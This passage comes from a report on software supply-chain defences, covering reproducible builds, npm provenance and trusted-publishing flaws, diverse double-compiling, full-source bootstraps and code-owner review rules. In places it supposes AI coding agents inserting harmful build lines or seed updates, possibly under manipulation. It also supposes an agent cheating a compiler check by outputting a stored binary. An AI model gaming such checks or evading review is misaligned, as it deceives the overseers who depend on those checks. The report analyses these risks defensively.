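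| Language and time zone | Dates and alphabetical order depend on the machine's settings | Use the same settings for every build |

Developers also trigger these problems deliberately to find them early. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, maintains disorderfs, a tool that makes a disk behave unpredictably during a build, for example by changing the order of files.

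Each fix is simple, but a great many programs need fixing. By May 2026, Debian's contributors had fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs, mostly in the original projects, so other distributions benefit too.

### How much software is reproducible

Published reproducibility rates vary widely, partly because they count different things. Debian's current stable release is trixie, and its next is forky. Nixpkgs is the package collection behind NixOS, another Linux distribution. F-Droid is a catalogue of open-source Android apps.

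| Collection | What the figure counts | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| Debian forky, May 2026 | Published packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs, rebuilt in the recorded environment | 97.2% |
| Debian trixie, May 2026 | The same | 95.6% |
| Debian forky, variation test | Packages built under deliberately different conditions | 95.4% |
| Nixpkgs, 2017–2023 | Past packages, rebuilt later | 69% to 91% |
| F-Droid, 2018–2026 | App versions that F-Droid had once reproduced and that could still be built | 94% |
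| PyPI | Rebuilds of popular Python releases by two different tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |

The first two figures are the most relevant to a Debian user because they come from the packages people download. The variation test, whose results Reproducible Builds publishes, is stricter because it is meant to find hidden causes of mismatch. It found 3.3% of packages unreproducible, and most of the rest failed to build. Levsen also gives a reproducibility rate of only 82.7% for trixie's security updates. That group is small, with just 15 source packages at fault, but users install these updates in a hurry.

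The Nixpkgs figures come from *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), which analysed more than 709,000 builds. Build dates caused about 15% of the mismatches, far fewer than one would expect from Levsen's list. This may be because Nix already sets a fixed date for most builds.

In a recent paper summarised by Reproducible Builds, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already reproduced once. Only 83% could still be built. Of those, 94% were reproducible, or about 78% of the total. Missing dependencies caused about three-quarters of the failed builds. An independent rebuild is therefore most useful soon after a release, while everything it needs is still available.

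Python's reproducibility rate is low, but most of the differences appear harmless. In *No Snake Oil*, another of the three papers, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be unimportant. Among rebuilds whose source matched, it accepted 60.2% of those from one tool and 78.9% of those from the other. This is a weaker check than identical hashes because users have to trust the rules for what counts as unimportant. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, argues that the registry first needs a defined way to do such rebuilds, and thinks it could work without any effort from package publishers.

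In May 2026 Debian's release team announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages", according to Reproducible Builds. Reproducibility had previously been only a recommendation. Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the testing version if the project's rebuilder can't reproduce them, and does the same to existing packages that are no longer reproducible. Older unreproducible packages can stay for now, and the release team can grant exceptions.

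### How many people check

A reproducible package protects users only after someone independent has rebuilt it. Levsen counted five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. These are small numbers for systems with millions of users, and some installations may not cover every package. Levsen asked the audience to set up more so that they would not have to put all their trust in him.

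Other projects are building similar services. OpenWrt, an operating system for home routers, now has a page of verification rebuilds. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in April that researchers have developed Lila, which spreads the monitoring for NixOS across many participants.

Debian users can run a command that looks up how many of their installed packages have been reproduced. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 had not been reproduced. The lookup takes a few seconds, but it relies on somebody else's rebuild and checks packages only after they are installed. A first version of repro-threshold, announced on the Reproducible Builds mailing list, connects rebuilders' results to Debian's package installer. Nobody seems to have published how many users run either tool, but the share is probably tiny.

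Several independent rebuilders can all miss a compiler that someone has tampered with, because they normally use the same compiler and their results would still match.

### What a provenance attestation contains

Most people will never rebuild the software they install, but their package manager can automatically check its provenance attestation. The attestation contains the artifact's hash, the source repository and commit, and the workflow that ran the build.

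Developers who publish to npm don't need to keep a signing key to sign provenance records. When a workflow runs, GitHub signs a short-lived token that identifies the repository and workflow. Sigstore, a free signing service, checks the token and issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. The npm tool uses the certificate to sign the record, then publishes the record with the package. The signed record therefore links the package to a workflow whose identity GitHub has confirmed.

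How much such a record is worth depends on who could have forged it. A framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades this in its build levels:

- Level 1 requires a record of how the artifact was built. It can be unsigned, so it helps to catch mistakes but is easy to fake.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the record, so a developer can't simply write one on a laptop.
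- Level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build from the others and to keep the signing key away from the build's own commands.

SLSA Build Level 3 rules out the kind of cache poisoning that hit Ultralytics, where files from one workflow contaminated another's release. But it doesn't require anyone to review the source or the build to be reproducible.

### How trusted publishing replaces stored tokens

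Trusted publishing uses the same identity tokens to decide who may release a package. The workflow presents its token to npm, and if the token matches the repository and workflow file that the maintainer named, npm returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). A thief who copies that credential has very little time to use it.

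Turning on npm's trusted publishing doesn't turn off the older publishing methods. GitHub announced at launch that npm would accept releases only from the authorised workflow. According to npm's current documentation, however, stored tokens and manual publishing keep working until the maintainer disallows tokens in a separate setting. If a team skips this step, an attacker who steals a token can still use it to publish a release.

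npm generates attestations automatically for trusted publishing from GitHub and GitLab, but only when both the repository and the package are public. Packages from the CI service CircleCI don't get one. A project can also switch attestations off with one line in `package.json`, a file that agents edit all the time.

Adoption of trusted publishing is incomplete even among important packages. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* examined the 27 most downloaded packages and found no sign of it in about half. Commit sells package scores and the sample is tiny, so the figure is only a rough indication. While so many packages lack attestations, a package manager can't reasonably refuse every package without one. It could still warn users when a package that normally has an attestation arrives without one, since someone may have published it with a stolen token.

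### The October 2026 flaw in npm's trusted publishing

Trusted publishing depends on npm identifying the right repository. Until recently, npm could identify the wrong one, and researchers at Bloom Security found that this let a person publish someone else's package without stealing any credential.

GitHub identifies a repository by its owner and name, such as `hello-team/hello-world`, and by a permanent number. If the owner renames, transfers or deletes the repository, the old name can become available to anyone. The identity tokens contained the permanent number, but npm checked only the name. Anyone who took over an abandoned name and created a workflow file with the expected filename could therefore publish the package. Bloom confirmed this with a package and repositories of its own.

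The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the attack worked only if the trusted repository had never published a version of the package, because npm started using the permanent number after the first release. Typical victims would have been maintainers who set up trusted publishing, never used it and later moved the repository.

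Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together they had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so most were obscure. The count excludes some popular repositories whose names GitHub reserves when their owner's account disappears.

GitHub had already recognised this kind of weakness in April 2026, when it announced that the tokens workflows use to log in to cloud services would include permanent numbers in the field those services check (GitHub, 2026). Without these numbers, the new owner of a recycled name could get into the old owner's cloud account. Bloom reported the npm problem on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom told Zorz that GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six further messages.

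GitHub announced the fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires unless the workflow publishes successfully within 48 hours, and that first release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. npm also stopped accepting tokens from workflows triggered by issue comments. It already rejected tokens from workflows triggered by `pull_request_target`. Zorz notes that GitHub didn't say whether it had tied older configurations to a permanent identity. If The Hacker News is right about the earlier behaviour, older configurations that had published a release were already safe. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

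An attestation would not have warned users, because a hijacked release would have had a valid one that listed the attacker's repository under the name users expected to see.

Bloom also argues that agents increase the danger of such flaws because they install so many packages. It estimates about 70 a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, based on its monitoring of dozens of organisations. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the affected packages. This shows that an agent can encounter an exposed package, but Adebayo doesn't claim that anyone had hijacked the package.

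### Malicious packages with valid attestations

Attackers have repeatedly published malware with genuine attestations. On 11 May 2026, a worm took six minutes to release 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript tools. According to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), the releases came through the project's own trusted publishing pipeline, and an outside researcher noticed them within 20 minutes.

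A similar attack hit Red Hat on 1 June, when attackers published more than 30 of its npm packages with a worm that stole credentials. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that the attackers used a maintainer's account to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches. The project's rules protected its main branch, which the attackers never touched. npm checked the workflow's filename but not its branch, so it accepted the releases. The attestations correctly listed the temporary branches, but nobody compared those branches with the one that releases should have come from.

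In September, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported yet another compromised package with valid provenance.

These records were accurate, so better signatures would not have helped. A person or program has to check each record against what is expected for the package and reject any that doesn't match. In the Red Hat case, a rule allowing releases only from the main branch would have been enough. A maintainer can enforce such a rule on npm by naming a GitHub environment in the configuration and limiting that environment to protected branches. This would probably have stopped the attack if the stolen account couldn't change the environment's settings.

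Staged publishing adds an approval step that a person can complete only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). The announcement also describes a package's configurations as independent and additive. Adding a strict configuration therefore doesn't cancel a loose old one, and teams should delete configurations they no longer use.

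### Would either defence have stopped SolarWinds?

An independent rebuild would have exposed the SolarWinds attack. A second machine building the same clean commit would have produced a program without the backdoor, so its hash would have differed from that of the compromised build. Cannon uses SolarWinds to show why third-party rebuilds matter.

Rebuilding SolarWinds' Orion software on a second machine and comparing the results could have revealed the backdoor only if three conditions held. The build had to be reproducible already, because otherwise the backdoor would have been one difference among many harmless ones. The second machine had to be out of the attackers' reach. And SolarWinds or a firm it trusted with the code had to do the rebuild, because Orion's source was private and customers could not rebuild it themselves.

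Provenance would have helped SolarWinds much less. The company's own build server would have issued the record, with the correct repository and commit and the hash of the tampered program. The record would have been valid, as the company's signature was. A hosted service that starts a new machine for every build would have made it harder for the attackers to stay on the server for months. The new machine provides that protection, and the record only shows that the team used one.

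### Would either defence have stopped XZ Utils?

A Debian-style rebuild of the backdoored XZ library would have produced a match, because it would have started from the same tampered release archive.

Rebuilding can reveal a tampered release archive if the rebuilder also builds from the repository. The rebuilder takes the repository at the commit for the release, runs the project's own tools to generate the missing setup files and builds the library. They then build the library from the archive with the same compiler and settings, and compare the two libraries. The generated setup files may differ for harmless reasons, but they are only used to run the build, so the finished libraries should be the same. For XZ 5.6.0, the libraries would have differed because only the archive contained the lines that inserted the backdoor.

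This comparison has limits. The backdoor appeared only in package builds for certain distributions, so a rebuilder working in a different environment would have got two clean libraries that matched. Different versions of the setup tools can also produce small differences in the result, which someone has to investigate. And if Jia Tan had put the trigger in the repository too, both builds would have contained it, although the trigger would then have been where people were most likely to look.

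A second approach compares the files instead of the finished programs. *VCAligner*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues and covered in the Reproducible Builds summary, uses a release archive's contents to find the commit it came from, then separates files that exist only in the archive from files that someone changed. XZ's extra build file would have been in the first group, along with the legitimate generated files.

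Auditing packages is difficult because there is so much material to check. In a study of 2,984 popular Python packages, version tags led to the right commit about 85% of the time. Auditing the rest would have meant checking more than 10.3 million commits. Matching by content reduced that number to fewer than 65,000, which makes the search practical for Python. The study did not cover C projects like XZ, whose archives often contain far more generated material.

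Distributions could also have made the XZ attack harder by requiring provenance. Jia Tan created the archives personally, so they could contain anything. If distributions had required a hosted workflow to build each archive from a public commit, Jia Tan would have had to hide the extra lines in the repository or the workflow file. Collin later admitted to never reviewing the folder where workflow files are kept, so the workflow file might have been the better hiding place.

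### Harmful configuration that passes both checks

Rebuilders use the same build configuration as the original build, so a matching result doesn't show that the configuration is safe. Levsen notes in the talk that insecure software is still insecure when it builds reproducibly. Suppose an agent adds a line to the Hello World program's build script that switches off a security feature in the finished program, and somebody merges it without reading it. Every rebuilder will run that line and get the same weakened program. The attestation will correctly list the team's repository, its main branch, its usual workflow and the commit that contains the line.

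If myNetwork's maintainer had merged Mythos 5's pull request, the same would have been true of its installers, and any attestation for them would have been accurate.

Reproducible builds protect against an agent that changes an artifact without changing the repository, for example by editing a file on the build server during a build. An independent rebuild would not contain that edit. The agent, or whoever is manipulating it, then has to put the harmful line in a file that people can review. This protection is useful, but it relies on reviewers to catch the line, and many agent pull requests get no visible review.

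Rebuilding can also catch some ordinary mistakes. If an agent replaces a pinned version with a wildcard, a rebuild a month later may download a newer release and produce output that doesn't match the original. This happens only if the rebuilder reads the configuration again. One that recreates a recorded environment, as Debian's does, will use the old version and report a match. A mismatch caused by a wildcard also looks like tampering at first, so if such mismatches are frequent, people could learn to ignore the warning.

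Agents can also weaken the checks, since much of the set-up is in files they edit. Teams should watch for the line in `package.json` that switches attestations off, and for changes to workflows that call other workflows. When one workflow calls another to publish a package, npm checks the name of the calling file, not the file that contains the publishing command. An edit to the second file can therefore change what gets released without touching the trusted file, so both files need the same protection.

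Attestations are probably most useful after someone finds a bad line. Each one lists a commit, so a team can work out which releases were built from commits that included the line, and withdraw only those. Cannon points out that recording the tools used in each build has a similar benefit. If a tool turns out to have been compromised, the team can find the affected artifacts even if nobody managed to reproduce them exactly. Without such records, a team that discovers an agent's mistake six months later may have to rebuild and replace everything it released in that time.

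## Checking compilers and building from a small seed

Rebuilding software can't expose a tampered compiler that all the rebuilders share. In a trusting-trust attack, recompiling that compiler from its source doesn't remove the tampering. A team can check the compiler using an unrelated one, or it can avoid ready-made compilers and build every tool from a starting program short enough for a person to check by hand.

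### How diverse double-compiling works

Henry Spencer posted the idea for the compiler check in a very short message in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper, then built on that paper in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), which works out the check in detail.

Suppose a team uses a compiler A, which is a finished program in machine code, and has s, the source code that A supposedly came from. The team wants to know whether A really does what s says. It also has T, a separate compiler that can compile s. If c(s, X) stands for the program that compiler X produces from s, the test has three steps:

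1. Compile s with T, which gives stage 1 = c(s, T).
2. Compile s again, this time with stage 1, which gives stage 2 = c(s, stage 1).
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

Two different compilers almost never produce identical machine code, so stage 1 will look very different from A. The method only needs the two to behave the same way. In Wheeler's example, two C compilers each compile a small program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, and the resulting programs contain different code but both print 4. Likewise, if A has not been tampered with, A and stage 1 both do what s specifies, so they should give the same output for the same input. When the input is s, both should output A itself.

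If A has been tampered with, it adds the tampering whenever it compiles s, so rebuilding s with A produces an identical copy and the tampering goes undetected. But T compiled stage 1 without adding the tampering, so stage 2 contains only what s describes and doesn't match A. Thompson's victims could have used an independent compiler this way to produce the clean copy they lacked.

Often, an older version of the compiler or a different compiler built A. In that case, T first has to compile the source of that parent compiler, and the resulting compiler then compiles s. People have to review both sources.

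### What a match proves

Wheeler wrote a formal proof of the method and checked the proof with software. One part shows that if stage 2 equals A, then A always behaves as s specifies. This assumes that T compiles s correctly and that nothing else in the test interferes with the result.

Another part of the proof shows that an honest compiler will always pass, under further assumptions. The compiler must be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input, and the team must be able to repeat the way A was originally built. Otherwise, a harmless difference such as a timestamp can make an honest compiler fail. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an attack.

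Wheeler recommends checking first that A can reproduce itself from s, that is, c(s, A) = A. In his experience this check often fails, for example because organisations don't record everything that went into the original build. The check acts as a control, because if A can't reproduce itself, a mismatch in the main test is not evidence of tampering.

T must be free of the tampering in A, but it doesn't have to be a good compiler. It can be slow or produce code for a different processor. It can even contain malicious code, as long as none of it affects this job. A bug in T that affects the job will probably cause a mismatch. The defender chooses T, possibly long after the attacker has finished, and can write a compiler that no attacker has seen.

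Testing with both compilers means an attacker has to tamper with both. If the team threw A away and used T for everything, it would depend entirely on T, which nobody has checked.

A match means that people can review s instead of machine code, but s could still be harmful. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions a 2016 discovery that an update to Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 was quietly adding data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. Wheeler doesn't think the method would typically detect something like that.

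### Tests on real compilers

Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers: tcc, a small C compiler; a small Lisp compiler; a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler; and GCC, the large C compiler that many Linux distributions use. GCC is the most important because it shows that the method isn't limited to toy examples. Wheeler credits a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, with helping to implement many attempts on GCC that should have worked but didn't, and to find out why. The challenges he lists include the results folder, an obsolete form of the `tail` command and a support library.

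The clearest use outside Wheeler's own research is a test of GNU Mes, a small C compiler for building other tools from source. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions (Guix, Nix and Debian) with three major versions of GCC and got identical results. They later repeated this with tcc. Wheeler welcomes the test but says it adds only limited confidence, because the three distributions used versions of the same compiler and shared other components, such as the C library and the Linux kernel.

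Few other public examples seem to exist, even though Wheeler published his first paper on the method in 2005. One likely reason is that the method needs a second compiler for the same language. C has several, but some newer languages have only one that can compile current code.

### How a few hundred bytes become a compiler

A Linux distribution needs a compiler to build its compiler, so it has to start from some ready-made programs, called its bootstrap seed. These seeds used to be large. The Guix project, which develops a GNU Linux distribution, puts the usual size at about 250 MB and says inspecting that much machine code is "next to impossible".

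In a full-source bootstrap, everything except a tiny seed is built from source code. The best-known seed is hex0, from the stage0 project. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, ignores comments and writes the corresponding bytes. For example, if a line contains `31 C0` and a comment explaining that this sets a register (a small store inside the processor) to zero, hex0 writes only the two bytes.

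The seed has its own source code in this format. Each pair of digits stands for exactly one byte, so a person can compare the seed with its source without trusting any compiler. According to GNU's manual for Mes, it may be hard to understand what such code does, but anyone should be able to verify that the bytes match the commented source. By one estimate, checking the seeds by hand takes about two days.

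Each tool then builds the next, which accepts a slightly more convenient language:

| Tool | What it can read |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Hexadecimal digits and comments |
| hex1 and hex2 | The same, plus labels, so that programmers don't have to count bytes to jump to another part of the program |
| M0 | Short names for the processor's instructions |
| cc_x86 | A small part of the C language |
| M2-Planet | A larger part of C |
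| GNU Mes | Scheme, and enough C to build a modified tcc |
| tcc | Enough C to build an old version of GCC |
| GCC 2.95, then 4.9 | Enough to build the rest of a modern toolchain |

The chain is indirect in places. The steps listed in GNU's manual include a version of tcc with 31 patches and old copies of several utilities. These old utilities are useful because they need less from the compiler that builds them.

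### Where the projects stand

According to stage0-posix's *Releases*, the seed for 32-bit x86 processors (the ordinary PC type) shrank from 357 bytes to 256, then 190 and finally 181. The 64-bit version is 229 bytes. An optional 632-byte shell runs the build steps so that nobody has to type them. The project also supports 64-bit ARM processors and RISC-V, an open processor design.

Guix announced its bootstrap from the 357-byte seed in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), noting that people had once thought it impossible. It works on 32-bit and 64-bit x86. The 357 bytes don't include a prebuilt copy of Guile, about 25 MB, which GNU's manual also lists and which Guix uses to run the build steps. This binary controls how Guix builds the compilers, although they aren't derived from it.

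Nixpkgs, NixOS's package collection, followed in January 2026. In *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), a log of its developers' chat, contributors confirmed that the merge had removed the ready-made archives on the supported platforms. Online comments put the Nixpkgs seed on x86 Linux at 181 bytes. The bootstrap starts from a stage0 seed, and the stage0 release notes give the same size for the current 32-bit version. *Trusting trust*, from the defence company Helsing, gives 256 bytes for the same chain, which was the size of an earlier version, but either seed is small enough to check by hand.

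The change doesn't cover all of Nixpkgs, because the compilers for Rust and Go still start from ready-made binaries. An independent compiler called mrustc could replace the Rust binaries, but its latest release at the time supported only Rust 1.74, so Nixpkgs would have had to build about 20 versions in sequence to reach the current one. Work on the small seed for other processors was still early and experimental, according to the forum thread *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*.

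live-bootstrap is more ambitious because it doesn't start from an existing operating system. A tiny seed boots the machine directly and builds a simple kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. Later steps build the compilers and a more capable kernel. However, a 2024 version of live-bootstrap's documentation describes the need for external preparation, such as assembling the files on another computer, as an unsolved problem.

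In a bachelor's thesis, Jansen (2025) extended this chain to build the Nix package manager from source and then install NixOS. A forum member who tried to repeat the process got a running Linux system, but the next step failed because a changed download address had altered a hash. Jansen had already fixed that problem, but the next attempt failed because the virtual machine couldn't download the seed. Ordinary technical problems like these limit how many people will independently repeat the process.

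### What people still have to trust

After the January merge, a Nixpkgs developer listed the things the bootstrap still needed that weren't built from source: an x86-compatible machine with its firmware, a running Linux kernel, a working copy of Nix and the stage0 seed. The developer pointed out that live-bootstrap can supply the kernel and Nix. This leaves the seed, which a person can read, and the hardware and firmware.

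Hardware is much harder to check. Wheeler thinks his method could in principle work on chips, but there is no simple way to test whether two chips are identical, and chip makers are often not legally allowed to see the full design of the components they use. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a form of processor sabotage that a single factory employee could carry out. An X-ray technique published in 2019 might eventually let designers compare a finished chip with its plans without damaging the chip.

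A full-source bootstrap also requires trusting a large amount of source code. It would have compiled the XZ backdoor like any other code if it had used the tampered release archive.

Most users also download packages from the project's servers instead of running the bootstrap themselves, so somebody has to repeat the build and compare the results. Engelen (2025) did this in December for the NixOS 25.11 installer, in *Reproducing the NixOS Minimal ISO*. He started from a 2020 copy of NixOS and built almost everything from source, with exceptions such as Go. Malicious code added to NixOS's ready-made packages after 2020 would probably have caused a mismatch. But the rebuild took place before the move to the small seed, so it presumably used the same ready-made bootstrap archive as the official build, and tampering in that archive would have affected both.

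### A trusting-trust attack without a compiler

*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested what such tampering could do, using the `strip` utility, which trims finished programs. Nixpkgs runs `strip` by default at the end of almost every package build, including the build that produces a new copy of `strip`.

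The researchers put a tampered `strip` into the ready-made seed and left all source code and build recipes unchanged. When the bootstrap built a new `strip` from clean source, the tampered one processed it and added the same tampering. The last copy in the chain then did the same to other packages. Thompson's compiler had to recognise its own source, so a large enough edit to that source could have stopped the attack. The tampered `strip` works only on finished programs, so it doesn't depend on what their source looks like.

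Malka and colleagues used this seed to build the graphical NixOS installer. Of the 3,791 programs in it that they could run from the command line, 3,790 printed the researchers' harmless test message. The exception was Firefox, whose recipe turns off `strip`. The affected programs were written in several languages, including C, Rust and Go. Every package built successfully and no functional test failed.

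Removing `strip` from the build wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the researchers found at least one other utility in the bootstrap that meets the same conditions.

They also argue that the usual checks would miss the attack. A rebuild from the same seed reproduces the tampering exactly. Diverse double-compiling changes the compiler but not `strip`, so the tampered copy processes both builds and the comparison shows no difference.

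### What survives the criticism

Malka and colleagues present their work as the first documented implementation of its kind in a real distribution. Critics online objected that the idea wasn't new. The principle is indeed old, since Thompson had said the attack would work with any program that handles other programs, but the critics don't refute the narrower claim about implementation. The experiment also shows how far one bad file could spread, which Thompson's remark did not show.

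A stronger objection, and a correct one, is that a full-source bootstrap never runs the tampered copy of `strip`. The seed contains no `strip`, so the first one is built from source and no tampered tool processes it. The paper doesn't claim that its attack would survive such a bootstrap, and it describes full-source bootstraps as addressing the problem at its root. The researchers tested a revision of Nixpkgs that still used the ready-made seed. By the time the paper appeared in July 2026, Nixpkgs had merged a replacement for that seed on x86.

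This defence protects only programs whose whole chain of tools starts from the small seed, which excluded Nixpkgs on ARM at the time of the merge. It also doesn't protect against malware already on the build machine that alters files during the bootstrap. Some critics argued that the paper shows only that an infected build machine produces infected software. But many machines download the seed, so an attacker who replaced it wouldn't need to break into each of them.

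Critics also replied that Wheeler's method can vary the whole environment, not just the compiler, and Wheeler's text supports them. His full notation treats the environment as an input to each compilation, and he requires the team to run the test in an environment it has good reason to trust. He also warns that an attacker could hide the trigger in the compiler's supporting software. A test that runs the same suspect `strip` on both sides doesn't meet his conditions.

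A team could catch this attack by building the package that contains `strip` on an unrelated system, with a different tool for the final step. It would then rebuild the package with the resulting tools and compare that second build with the distribution's copy. If only the distribution's `strip` has been tampered with, the two will differ. The test of GNU Mes was a partial version of this check, because it ran on three distributions that presumably each supplied their own `strip`.

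Malka and colleagues are therefore right about a test that changes only the compiler, but Wheeler's method can do more than they suggest. Their most useful result is that independent rebuilds of a package, however many agree, cannot reveal tampering in a seed they all share. Any distribution that still starts from ready-made tools has this weakness, even if all its packages are reproducible.

### If agents write the bootstrap recipes

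Bootstrap recipes are build configuration too, and the most sensitive line in them may be the hash that identifies the seed. Malka and colleagues list an authorised seed update as one way an attacker could get a tampered seed into a distribution. An agent that proposes such updates could introduce a bad seed the same way, either because it was manipulated or because it fetched the wrong file.

Reviewers can miss a bad update. In *Bootstrap-files updates amplifiy exploit of any package into exploit of every package*, a NixOS forum thread, a member describes checking a seed update that had already been merged. Its download address didn't work, and nobody had noticed, which the member took as proof that nobody was checking the hashes. The files turned out to be correct, but the member could verify them only because the original build was still available.

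Nobody can tell whether a hash is right by looking at it. The member proposed that every seed update should include commands for repeating the work, and that whoever merges it should confirm that they ran the commands and checked the result. Others suggested automatic checks or limits on who may approve these changes. All of this applies equally to updates from agents.

A person can check a 181-byte seed directly, but a smaller seed needs a longer chain of recipes. Agents could help, since much of the work is tedious and few people do it. One of the main contributors to the Nixpkgs bootstrap was a college student working in her free time. But every additional recipe or patch is another place for a harmful line, and the bootstrap will run that line as written. Reviewers can at least repeat the build quickly. The student estimated that an earlier version of the chain took 20 to 30 minutes on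 a laptop.

### If independent compilers become cheap

Agents could also help by writing the second compiler that Wheeler's method needs. This has taken people a lot of work. One person has written most of mrustc, an alternative Rust compiler, and Rust keeps changing while they catch up. Malka and colleagues report that Camlboot built a chain of simple implementations for OCaml and checked the result with diverse compilation. Wheeler lists another recent alternative, Laurent Huberdeau's *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell* (January 2026), which starts from the standard Unix command language.

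A compiler for this purpose is much easier to write than one for everyday use, because it has to compile only one program correctly. It can be slow and lack most features. A trusting-trust backdoor does not appear in the source code, so an agent that learned from public source code would have no backdoor to copy. An attacker's tampered tools would probably not recognise the new compiler if the attacker had never seen it.

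Compilers that are easy to produce are not necessarily independent. If the team builds the new compiler with the suspect one, or runs both on the same suspect system, both compilers can contain the same tampering. Compilers written by the same AI model are also less diverse than compilers written by unrelated people, although it is unclear how much this matters for a test that needs only one untampered T.

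A more practical concern is that the agent could cheat. The test checks for a bit-for-bit match, which an agent could produce without writing a real compiler, for example by writing a program that outputs a stored copy of A. The team should therefore prevent the agent from accessing A and the comparison. Someone also has to read the new compiler closely enough to confirm that it compiles the source, which is feasible if the compiler is small.

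## Review rules and AI reviewers for build configuration

Rebuilding a program faithfully doesn't protect against a harmful line in its build script, so a reviewer has to catch the line before the merge. Code-hosting platforms offer rules that require this review for sensitive files, and AI reviewers now read many changes that people don't. Studies provide reasonable evidence on how well people and AI reviewers find flaws in application code, but very little on how well they find them in build configuration.

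### Rules for sensitive files

A team on GitHub can use a file called CODEOWNERS to list who is responsible for particular files. If the Hello World team lists its most experienced developer as the owner of the Dockerfile and the workflow folder, GitHub asks that person for a review whenever a pull request changes either one.

Requesting a code owner's review doesn't block the merge unless an administrator separately turns on required owner approval, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. Small mistakes in the CODEOWNERS file can also leave a file unprotected, because GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the person named lacks write access. An agent can't escape an owner's review by removing that owner in the same pull request, because GitHub uses the version of CODEOWNERS on the target branch. But once merged, the edit would weaken the rule for the next pull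 request, so CODEOWNERS needs an owner too.

Since November 2025, GitHub administrators have also been able to require a set number of approvals from a named team for chosen files, optionally across a whole organisation. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) gives workflow files as an example. The rule is in the settings, so an agent that can only edit files can't change it.

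| Rule | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Owner approval for sensitive files | A merge that nobody responsible for the build has approved | Files that the team forgot to list, such as a Makefile |
| Approval from someone other than the person directing the agent | One person requesting and approving a change alone | Approvals given without reading the change |
| No automatic merging | A merge as soon as the tests pass | A person who merges just as quickly |
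| Separate credentials for building and publishing | A bad build step using the publishing key | A bad line that the publishing job releases as normal |
| Labels for agents' work | Nothing directly, but they help a team trace related changes later | Work that a developer submits without a label |

If a GitHub repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that this is meant to ensure an independent review. The rule depends on GitHub knowing who directed the agent. If a developer runs a different agent through a separate account, GitHub may treat the two as unrelated and accept the developer's approval. In a project with a single maintainer, nobody else is available to approve the change.

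By default, CI workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until a person approves the run, so an edited workflow can't use the repository's secrets before anyone has seen the edit. However, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced in March that administrators could turn off the approval requirement to get test results sooner.

Soualhi and Suleiman recommend combining several of these rules. For workflow folders and server templates, they would disable automatic merging and require approval from at least one person other than the author. OWASP's longer list of sensitive files includes Makefiles, package scripts and agents' instruction files. A long list can add a lot of review work, because GitHub applies these rules to whole files. An owner of `package.json` has to approve every routine version change as well as the rare edit to an install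 script, and may start approving them all without looking.

Separate credentials are also important for AI reviewers, because these reviewers read text written by strangers. OWASP advises against giving review bots deployment keys or write access to secrets. It also recommends recording which developer approved each AI-generated change and which tool and model version produced it. If a model later proves faulty, the team can use these records to find its other changes.

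It is unclear whether AI labels make reviewers more careful. Among pull requests from outside contributors, those from agents got fewer reviews. Within one company, however, AI-labelled changes were no less likely to get a human review than the same author's other changes.

### How many projects name owners

Few projects used CODEOWNERS before agents became common. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) examined GitHub's 10,000 most-starred repositories as of October 2024 and found the file in 675. Errors prevented the researchers from reading 30 of these files. Of the remaining 645 repositories, 64% had a rule covering every file. Only 14 named the workflow folder, although several dozen more named the folder that contains it.

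Owners reviewed, approved or merged only 19% of all pull requests in the 222 repositories that the researchers studied in detail. Many of the other pull requests didn't touch an owned file, and the researchers didn't record whether approval was compulsory. The figure therefore shows that naming an owner doesn't guarantee a review, but it is weak evidence of how well compulsory approval works.

After projects adopted a CODEOWNERS file, the number of reviews per pull request stayed about the same, while the owners' share of them rose from 20% to 25%. The file seems to have mostly shifted review work to the owners. That could still help with build files, which many developers don't understand well. Lulla and colleagues didn't measure whether the owners caught more flaws, and no published study seems to have done so.

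### How well people find planted flaws

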